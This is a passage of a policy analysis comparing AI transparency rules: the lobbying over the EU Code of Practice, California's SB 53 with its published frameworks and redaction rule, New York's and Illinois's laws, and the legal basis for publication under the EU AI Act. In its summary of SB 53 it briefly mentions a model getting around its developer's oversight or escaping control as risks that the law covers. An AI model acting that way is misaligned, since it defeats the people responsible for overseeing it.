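Companies and trade associations said much less about publication in their public statements. When Google agreed to sign the Code on 30 July 2025, it wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could chill model development in Europe. Google did not specify whether it meant exposure to the public, integrators or the authorities. Its other reservations were about copyright and slower approvals.

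Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" in February, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). In July he said that the final Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports. He also said this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’*. Kaplan did not mention publication in any of these remarks, and by then the drafters had already cut most of the provisions for it.

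xAI's choice is more revealing. It signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment to publish summaries, and rejected the transparency chapter, which requires hardly any publication. Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, quotes the company as calling the requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Publication is therefore unlikely to have been xAI's main objection.

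When OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the code, it raised no objection to publication and cited the safety framework and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that it already published. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) again pointed to these documents and asked for rules that were "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". A company can be content to publish documents of its choice without wanting a legal requirement to publish specific ones. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, another signatory, has argued that Europe's key problem is fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

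The trade associations focused on workload. In an April open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), a group of European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained of "heavy and complicated requirements and reporting obligations". They did not mention publication or trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counts twelve associations behind the letter, while a copy of the letter lists fifteen, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum. A second appeal in May, described in eco's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2025), objected to external audits and extensive documentation. Neither appeal adds much to the case for secrecy, because a confidential report can be as burdensome as a public one.

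The industry is divided on whether to require less transparency. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, said the third draft's reduced transparency requirements were concerning for smaller actors. Small firms often build on other developers' models, so they depend on what those developers disclose.

### The dispute over access to the drafting

Critics say the largest companies had better opportunities than anyone else to make their case. In April 2025 two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access, and sources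 said these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and could react to others' comments only with emojis.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber the developers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the July letter on transparency, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

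The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is difficult to reconcile with provider-only workshops, unless he meant only the channels that everyone shared. A reasonable defence of such workshops is that drafters need to know whether companies can comply with the Code, but Regnier did not offer it in the remarks Kroet quotes.

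The investigators' best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the list of optional risks, and the third draft included that change. The investigators have less evidence of influence over the publication requirements. They report that the third draft weakened commitments to publish information on how companies respect copyright holders' opt-outs, but their investigation came out two months before the Commission deleted the public transparency provisions, so it cannot show who persuaded the Commission to delete them. The MEPs' complaint that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft comes closer to showing this, but it concerns access to the text, not the reason for the deletion.

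Corporate Europe Observatory also says that lobbying had already weakened the Act's own duties for general-purpose models during the December 2023 negotiations. If so, the legislators' choice of who may see the documentation partly reflects what companies wanted, which makes it weaker evidence of where the public interest lies.

The two groups also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, arguing that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft to introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or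 summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

The European Ombudsman has since taken up a different complaint, from an MEP, about possible discrepancies between the Act's requirements and the Code's. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to explain the matter more clearly.

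## California's published frameworks and the redactions it allows

Companies could also publish their safety documents with the sensitive passages removed. California has required this of the largest developers since January 2026, under a law called SB 53. Supporters accept that some details would help rivals or attackers, as Google and Microsoft argued in Europe, but would cut only those details. In its fullest form, this approach also gives the authorities the removed passages, which California's law does only in part.

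### Why supporters want a public version

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the most powerful models, and asked a group of academics for principles to guide a new one. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), argues that disclosures should go to whoever can make best use of them. (Rishi Bommasani also co-wrote the transparency chapter of the EU Code.) Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, partly because governments have limited resources, so the report concludes that policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency". It adds that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes a better audience.

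Bommasani and colleagues take their historical evidence from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming well, but the company called such projections speculative. These cases show why outsiders need to know what a company has learned about its own product. They are weaker support for relying on a company's own summary, which can also play down risks. Bommasani and colleagues concede this and want independent checks alongside publication, an approach they call "trust but verify".

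Bommasani and colleagues answer the objections about security and trade secrets by dividing information according to who should receive it. Companies can publish general descriptions of a risk, but should first give details of a specific weakness to the people who can fix it. The company whose filter caught fewer requests about nerve agents when they were written in Hungarian would repair the filter before publishing the figures. Publishing facts that competitors already know does little harm, and companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government if it keeps that information secure. Bommasani and colleagues also believe that the industry's practices are still so immature that companies could disclose more without giving up much security or competitive advantage. That was plausible in June 2025, but becomes less plausible as companies publish more.

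The First Amendment also constrains disclosure laws, because a duty to disclose compels speech. Courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A release date easily meets that description, but a company's judgement that its model is acceptably safe might not.

Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Encode AI (2025) promoted the bill using the working group's phrase, "trust-but-verify". The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told legislators that companies would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee's analyst gave another reason for holding companies to a common duty: their existing reports on their models differ so much in depth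 that readers may think one model is safer than another only because its developer wrote a different kind of report.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported SB 53. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had already proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, with redactions, and that lying about compliance with the framework become illegal. The ban on lying would give employees a clear violation to report, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. Anthropic wanted a law mainly because companies that publish voluntarily can stop. It told the legislature that without SB 53 developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The argument is a good one, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. The company already published such documents, so the law would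 require little change from it and would hold its rivals to the same practice.

Anthropic has since gone further, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that because AI is advancing so quickly, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and governments need to play a larger part.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The EU presumes systemic risk at one-tenth of this threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have to produce a full set of safety documents in the EU but none in California.

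A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with much more extensive duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small firms, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful models. The legislature used revenue anyway, to spare smaller firms.

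SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover discrimination, copyright or privacy.

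A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company:

- decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it then applies
- reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside evaluators
- protects the model's parameters from theft
- responds to safety incidents
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

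The company must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, how it updates the framework and who makes sure that staff follow it. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Developers may put all this in a system card.

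Some information goes only to the state. Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are available under California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

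### How the law enforces these duties

SB 53 prescribes topics for the framework but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Instead, it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless. The drawback is that a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

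California's ban on false statements partly makes up for the redactions it allows. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

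California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement or fails to report an incident. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone may not deter much. A lawsuit showing that a company had ignored its own safety promises might deter it more. The statute provides no comparable fine for smaller frontier developers.

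Before September 2025, the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The legislature dropped the audits and cut the fines to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The final law therefore still relies on trust in developers but provides less verification than the earlier bill.

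### The redaction rule

When a frontier developer publishes a document to comply with the law, it may remove passages only if this is "necessary" for one of the following reasons:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company might write that it removed two paragraphs on how a filter recognises disguised requests because they would help people evade it. Readers would not learn how the filter works, but they would know something was missing and could question the reason.

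The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary, and no official has to approve them. SB 53 also has no routine procedure for sending the full text to the state. If the Attorney General sued over a redaction, the five-year rule would presumably ensure that the full text still existed for a court to examine. But the Attorney General would need some reason to suspect the redaction without having read the redacted text. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

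The redaction rule also matters less for the transparency report than for the framework, because large developers have to publish the framework itself but only summaries of their risk assessments. A summary can leave out an embarrassing test without any redaction, so the company has nothing to mark or justify, although it would break the law if the omission made the summary materially misleading.

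Business groups objected even to having to justify redactions. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, which had also lobbied on the EU Code, argued that it would be better not to require companies to disclose confidential information at all. That would protect secrets at least as well, but readers could not tell whether a document was simply short or had major omissions.

The same groups warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal risk from the Office of Emergency Services. They quoted the working group's advice that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities with care, but that advice is about warning those who can fix a flaw before news of it spreads. The working group explicitly supported giving sensitive commercial information to the government if the government could keep it secure. The groups reasonably questioned whether it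 could, but the working group had not warned against confidential reporting itself.

### California and the EU compared

The table compares the duties of a large frontier developer in California with those of a company in the EU that has signed the Code and whose model carries systemic risk.

| Information or document | California under SB 53 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, training energy | No duty to publish or file | AI Office on request; integrators get the parameter count as a band; no duty to publish |
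| Release date, intended uses | Published in the transparency report | On the Model Documentation Form; no duty to publish |
| Training data | Not covered; a separate state law, AB 2013, applies | Public training-content summary; more detail for authorities on request |
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary for systemic risk |
| Risk assessment of a particular model | Summaries published at release, with redactions | Full model report sent to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary for systemic risk |
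| Passages withheld from the public | Developer keeps them for five years; no routine duty to hand them over | AI Office sees them, unless national security law forbids it |

The main contrast is in the last three rows. California does not require developers to publish parameter counts or training energy either, so SB 53 is a precedent for publishing only a few basic entries in the Model Documentation Form. Supporters of the July 2025 letter on the EU Code have a stronger case for citing California, because they asked for publication of the safety framework and the model report.

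In its original form, the invented 200-billion-parameter model used about a thirty-fifth of the training computation needed for SB 53 to cover it. Suppose instead that its provider trained it on 90 trillion tokens, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU Code. By the same approximation as before, training would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations and, at the same efficiency, 97,500 megawatt-hours of electricity.

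The public would still have no right to see the parameter count or the energy figure in either place, and SB 53 would not give California's officials that right.

If the provider used the model in-house for some months before release, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. In the EU, the model report need not reach the AI Office until the model goes on the market, so California officials might learn of such a risk first.

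The provider would publish its transparency report in California when it released the model. The provider might state that its chemical weapons filter worked less well in some languages, and redact their names until it had fixed the problem. California's officials would be able to read the same web page as everyone else, while officials in Brussels would have the full model report, including the results for each language.

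California generally gives the public more information than the EU does, but gives its own officials much less. Neither law alone creates the arrangement that Bommasani and colleagues described, with a public version and a fuller one for the government. A company subject to both laws comes fairly close to it, because anyone in Europe can read the web page that California requires.

### New York's detail and Illinois's auditors

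New York originally went further than California. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to give the state's homeland security division and Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act also provided for annual independent audits, with a redacted summary report to be published.

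Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but said it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she and the legislature had already agreed on amendments, which bring the act into line with California's law. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

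The new text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has California's thresholds, transparency report and redaction rule, almost word for word. The duty to show unredacted protocols to officials is gone from the transparency requirements, and so is the audit. Some differences remain:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California asks only how it "approaches" them. This might make it harder to comply with a page of generalities.
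- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act. Large developers must file a statement with it that names their main owners, and pay its running costs.

A dedicated office with its own funding may matter more than the law's wording, because officials with time to read the published documents are more likely to notice an inadequate one.

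Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Industry lobbyists had not opposed the general plan. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, they urged legislators to follow New York and California to create a "de facto" national standard.

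Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may insist that the auditor read the material on the company's premises and take no copies or notes.

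The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Even if they ask for access to the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version.

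So in Illinois a private firm may read documents that the state's own officials have no clear right to see. This arrangement is odd, but it fills a gap in California's law. The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor can compare the published and unredacted versions of a framework and judge whether the redactions were necessary. But the audit only tests whether the company obeyed the act and its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass with a dangerous model.

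Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, as the ODI wanted for the EU's Model Documentation Form.

### What is in force, and whether federal law could override it

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois act also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028.

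The federal government has threatened state laws of this kind since before SB 53 passed. When the working group published its report in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI (Government Technology, *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*), which it did not adopt. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

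SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California may let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, but only for incident reporting. A federal incident-reporting system could therefore replace that part of the law without changing the duty to publish frameworks.

A federal statute that replaced the state laws could still require publication. Anthropic wants Congress to adopt a national standard that requires companies to publish their frameworks, partly so that they face the same rules throughout the country. If a federal statute overrode the state laws without requiring publication, publication would become voluntary again, and companies could withdraw the documents that SB 53 now requires.

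## Whether the AI Act allows a duty to publish

California's legislature put its duty to publish into a statute, whereas in the EU independent experts tried to put one into the Code of Practice. On 3 July 2025 the Commission told participants in the drafting that the AI Act gave no legal basis for the code's provisions on public transparency. If the Commission was right, supporters of publication have to get the Act amended; otherwise, they only need to get the code changed.

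The AI Act leaves almost no room for a general duty to publish technical documentation, but it can support a duty to publish some of what the safety documents contain.

### Parliament's plan for a public database

Legislators considered a much more public system before adopting the present one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for amendments to the Commission's proposal that covered "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Providers would have had to register each model in an EU-wide database before making it available, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The Commission had designed this database for high-risk AI systems, and its original proposal made the contents public.

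The European Parliament wanted each entry to include names and contact details, the provider's data sources, the computing power and time used for training, the model's performance on benchmarks, and the results of internal and external tests. The provider would also have had to describe the model's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks, what it had done about those risks, and why it could not remove the ones that remained.

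The list applied to every foundation model and combined material that the Act and the Code now divide between technical documentation and safety documents. The provider of the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model owes no safety documents today, but it would have had to explain the model's unresolved risks in public. The explanation might have been short, since Parliament asked only for descriptions and set no minimum level of detail.

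By late 2023 the negotiators were discussing codes of practice instead. In a note, the Council of the EU (2023) asked member states whether they could accept a new approach to general-purpose models, and whether future codes for models with systemic risk might also cover energy consumption. The final Act has a public database for high-risk systems but requires no entries for general-purpose models. The information that Parliament wanted in one place now goes to several readers.

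| Item in Parliament's database entry | Who sees it under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Everyone, through the training-content summary |
| Computing power, training time, size | Authorities on request; integrators get the size as a band |
| Capabilities and limitations | Integrators and the AI Office |
| Test results | AI Office |
| Risks, safeguards and remaining risks | AI Office, for models with systemic risk; a public summary if necessary |

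The Act did keep one public list, of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish this list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline, and as of December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published the list. It would contain little more than names, but outsiders could see from it which providers owe safety documents. Without it, someone who finds no summary on a company's website cannot be sure that the company had any such documents to summarise.

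### How the Code's publication duties changed

The drafters hardly changed their position on publishing technical documentation. The sentence encouraging signatories to consider publication is the same in the second draft of December 2024, the third draft of March 2025 and the final chapter by Oliver and Bommasani. But the drafters reduced what the documentation must contain. The second draft would have given integrators the exact number of parameters and given the AI Office a description of all tests and their results.

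CAIDP's complaint about the third draft therefore applied equally to the second, which also did not require companies to publish technical documentation. The third draft did weaken a commitment on copyright. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that providers had previously committed to publishing a summary of their copyright policy and were now only encouraged to do so.

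The main dispute was over the safety documents. Under Commitment 21 of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would have published their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions, whether or not publication was necessary to reduce a risk. The drafters had already softened this commitment after providers complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. A company could publish a system card instead of the model report.

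The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the condition that still governs publication. Under Commitment II.16, signatories would publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The drafters said that publishing these documents was already common industry practice, but that the change would align the Code better with the Act. They had therefore dropped an unconditional duty four months before the Commission said there was no legal basis for it.

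| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When signatories must publish | Always | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk | If and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Safety framework | Redacted version | Redacted version | Summary |
| Model report | Redacted version, or a model or system card | Redacted version, or a summary | Summary |
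| Commercial secrets | Removable if the harm is disproportionate to the benefit to society | Same | Removable if sensitive |
| Exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models | No | No | Yes |
| Articles of the Act cited | None | 55(1)(b) and 56(2)(d) | 53(1)(a) and 55(1) |

The third draft still required much more than the final Code. Its Measure II.16.1 listed three benefits that could justify publication: public awareness of systemic risks, society's resilience to them, and their detection. A summary of a model report had to explain how the company assessed the risks and why it decided to release the model. Measure 10.2 of the final Code omits the list of benefits and requires only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

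The change to the rule on commercial secrets may matter as much as the condition. Under both earlier drafts, a company that wanted to remove sensitive commercial information had to weigh the harm of publishing it against the benefit. Suppose a signatory had shortened its safety tests to release a model before a competitor did. The testing schedule might be commercially sensitive, but the public would benefit greatly from knowing about it. The signatory could find it hard to justify removing the schedule under the third draft, and much easier under the final Code.

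### Whether the Commission restored part of the duty

It is unclear exactly what the Commission deleted. The main account of the 3 July meeting is the joint letter on the European Writers' Council's website, in which the coalition objected to a deletion and asked the Commission to restore the wording of the second or third draft. Bertuzzi reported that MEPs were still protesting the deletion on 9 July, but the Code published the next day contained Measure 10.2, headed "Public transparency".

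The Commission may have removed the whole duty and then restored a weaker version within the week. Or it may have removed only the separate commitment on public transparency, and Measure 10.2 may already have been in the text under the documentation commitment. The coalition might have thought the measure too weak to count.

The coalition's letter makes a partial restoration somewhat more likely. Its signatories would have accepted the third draft, which also made publication conditional, so they probably would not have called a similarly conditional text a deletion. The Commission would also have had little reason to say that publication had no legal basis if it was keeping a duty to publish.

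But some evidence points against a restoration. The MEPs alleged that most providers had already received the full final draft, and if so, little redrafting can have remained. Benifei told Andrews that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text, but he did not mention publication. The later praise from him and McNamara, reported by CADE, is consistent with either explanation. Neither the Commission nor the drafters appear to have confirmed a restoration.

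In a statement on the safety chapter, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters mention "challenging legal constraints" but don't say what they were. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the Code to 13 independent experts, but those experts received legal advice from the Commission's AI Office. The Commission's reading of the Act therefore had considerable influence on what they could write.

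### The legal arguments against a duty

The wording of Article 53 strongly supports the Commission's position on technical documentation. Providers draw up this documentation "for the purpose of providing it, upon request" to authorities. The article uses the phrase "publicly available" only for the training-content summary and, in Article 53(2), for what an open-source provider has to release to qualify for the exemption.

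Courts often infer from such a contrast that legislators left something out on purpose. Parliament's database strengthens the inference, because legislators had a public version before them and adopted something else. This is not conclusive, since negotiators may drop a proposal they don't object to in order to win a concession elsewhere. But a code that required every provider to publish its completed Form would be hard to describe as merely explaining Article 53.

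The confidentiality rules are a weaker argument against a duty to publish. Article 53(7) applies Article 78's protections to information that authorities obtain, and Article 55(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, does the same for information about models with systemic risk. These provisions bind only those who receive the documents, so they do not rule out a law requiring the company to publish a redacted version. They show that legislators expected the documents to contain secrets, which is a good reason to allow redactions but does not show that everything else must stay confidential.

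A broader objection is that a code cannot change the Act. Companies and trade associations raised it against the drafts. MEPs raised it too, but from the other side, because they wanted to stop the drafters from making the assessment of some risks voluntary. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March to the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, they argued that a code should not "reinterpret and narrow down" what legislators had agreed. They relied on rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, that essential rules belong in legislation. The same principle counts against adding duties to the Act, including a duty in the Code to publish more than the Act requires.

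Supporters of publication can reply that signing the Code is voluntary, and that a company that signs has agreed to its contents. Article 56(2) requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which suggests that a code may contain more. The AI Omnibus has strengthened this reply. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, so an ambitious code is less likely to become law without a vote. However, a provider that dislikes publication can avoid any commitment that goes beyond the Act by declining to sign.

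### The provisions cited in the joint letter

The July coalition argued that the Act itself supports publication, citing Articles 1, 56(2)(d) and 95(2) of the Act and Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). None of these provisions requires a company to publish anything, although some support the coalition's case more than others.

Article 1 sets out the Act's purposes, including trustworthy AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The coalition argued that AI cannot be trustworthy without transparency, and that people need information to make informed decisions and use their right to a legal remedy. A court could use Article 1 to choose between two plausible readings of an unclear provision. But it could not easily use a statement of purpose to create a duty that the detailed articles omit, especially since Article 1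 also lists support for innovation as a purpose.

The appeal to Article 95 is a mistake. That article concerns codes of conduct, under which companies voluntarily apply some of the Act's standards to AI systems, whereas Article 56 governs the Code of Practice. The coalition relied on Article 95(2) because it mentions the EU's ethical guidelines and the promotion of AI literacy, both of which arguably favour public information. But Article 95(2) suggests these topics for codes of conduct, so it does not govern what the Code of Practice includes.

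Article 169 TFEU is more relevant, but mainly to legislators. It commits the EU to promoting consumers' right to information, which the EU normally does by passing laws or supporting what member states do. Parliament and the Council could cite it to defend an amendment requiring publication. It does not give the Commission or a group of experts the power to impose that duty, and it would be difficult to enforce directly against a company.

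The coalition's best citation was Article 56(2)(d), which the drafters had also used in the third draft. It requires the AI Office to aim for codes that cover measures to assess and manage systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", in proportion to those risks. A code can therefore cover how companies document their safety work. The provision does not specify who should read the documentation, so the coalition still needed another argument for publishing it.

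### Why Article 55 gives a better basis

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. Unlike Article 56, it binds providers directly, and does not limit them to particular methods. If a provider cannot adequately reduce a risk without telling people about it, the duty to mitigate should include telling them. The coalition argued that publication helps society to limit the harm. That argument fits Article 55 well, but the coalition's letter mentions Article 55 only in a quotation from Article 56.

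Both the third draft and the final Code cite Article 55 as a basis for publication. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that public transparency had no legal basis in the Act. Perhaps the Commission meant only that the Act gives the public no general right to see safety documents. That position would be defensible and consistent with Measure 10.2.

A duty based on Article 55 has to be conditional. The article requires companies to reduce risk, so it supports publication only where publication reduces risk. Suppose the provider of the larger invented model, trained on 90 trillion tokens, has a model report with four findings:

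| Finding in the model report | Does Article 55 support publishing it? |
|---|---|
| The model is unusually good at breaking into old hospital software | Probably, as a general warning, because hospitals can update their systems |
| Its chemical weapons filter works badly in Hungarian | Not before the repair, because publication would help attackers |
| The company plans to improve the model's coding ability within six months | Perhaps, if others need time to prepare |
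| The company disagrees with an outside evaluator about one test | Perhaps, if other experts could help settle the question |

The table also shows that Article 55 is a better basis for publishing particular findings than for publishing whole documents. A hospital needs the warning, but not a long account of how the company allocates responsibility for risk. A summary can reasonably meet the duty if it includes the findings that outsiders can act on. If it omits them, it may satisfy the Code's list of contents without satisfying Article 55.

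Much then depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". On a strict reading, publication is unnecessary whenever the AI Office could achieve the same result by reading the report and putting pressure on the company. The safety chapter gives some support to a more generous reading. In its recitals, Samwald and colleagues ask for an interpretation focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk, invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking, and recognise the importance of involving civil society and academia. They also preserve commercial confidentiality. A signatory would have difficulty reconciling a practice of never publishing anything with these recitals, but could probably reconcile publishing a short, cautious summary with them.

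According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and to require them to reduce risks. If it had serious concerns about a model, it could arguably order the provider to warn the people at risk. The provider could challenge the order in court, and the case might finally produce a ruling on how far the duty to mitigate extends.

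None of this applies to the technical documentation of ordinary models. The 200-billion-parameter model falls outside Article 55, so its provider does not have the duty to mitigate systemic risk that could give rise to a duty to publish. Requiring the provider to publish the model's parameter count or energy use would take an amendment to Article 53.

### Asking the Commission for its copies

Regulation 1049/2001 offers another possible route to the documents. It gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Applicants do not have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

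The right has exceptions. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however useful the information might be. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. In the example above, the Commission would almost certainly withhold the finding about the Hungarian filter. An applicant would have a much better argument for seeing the warning about hospital software.

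The Court of Justice considered how these rules apply to companies' regulatory files in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, decided in January 2020. PTC had sent the European Medicines Agency (EMA) a clinical study report to obtain approval for a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Another company asked for the report, and EMA decided to release it with some redactions. PTC argued that EMA should have presumed the entire report confidential.

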